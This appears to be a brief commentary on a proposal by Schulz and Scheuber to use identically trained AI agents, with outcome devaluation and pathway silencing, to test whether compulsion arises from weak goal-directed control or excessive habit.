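Schulz and Scheuber propose using AI agents to compare theories of compulsion. Experimenters would train two identical copies of an agent to respond to cues for rewards, one copy briefly and the other at length. They would then devalue one outcome and test both copies without feedback. If weak goal-directed control causes compulsion, both copies should keep responding and know little about which response earns which outcome. If excessive habit causes it, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and it should still know which response earns which outcome.

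The researchers would also silence the pathway linking cues directly to responses, which should restore normal behaviour only in the second case. This step is the most informative part of the experiment, because a language model has read descriptions of habits and might imitate the expected behaviour. The step is possible only if the agent has a habit pathway that researchers can identify. They could also describe the whole training history to an untrained copy and see whether it behaves the same way.

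Schulz and Scheuber mention the theory that repetition itself strengthens habits, but leave it out because it makes the same predictions here as excessive habit. Machines would allow a direct test, since two copies could perform the same actions equally often while only one earned rewards. With an ordinary policy-gradient rule, though, we already know that the copy whose reward is always zero wouldn't change, however often it repeated the action. An agent could develop a value-free habit only if its designers had included a rule that strengthens repeated actions. The experiment could therefore show what behaviour such a rule would produce, but not whether people have one.
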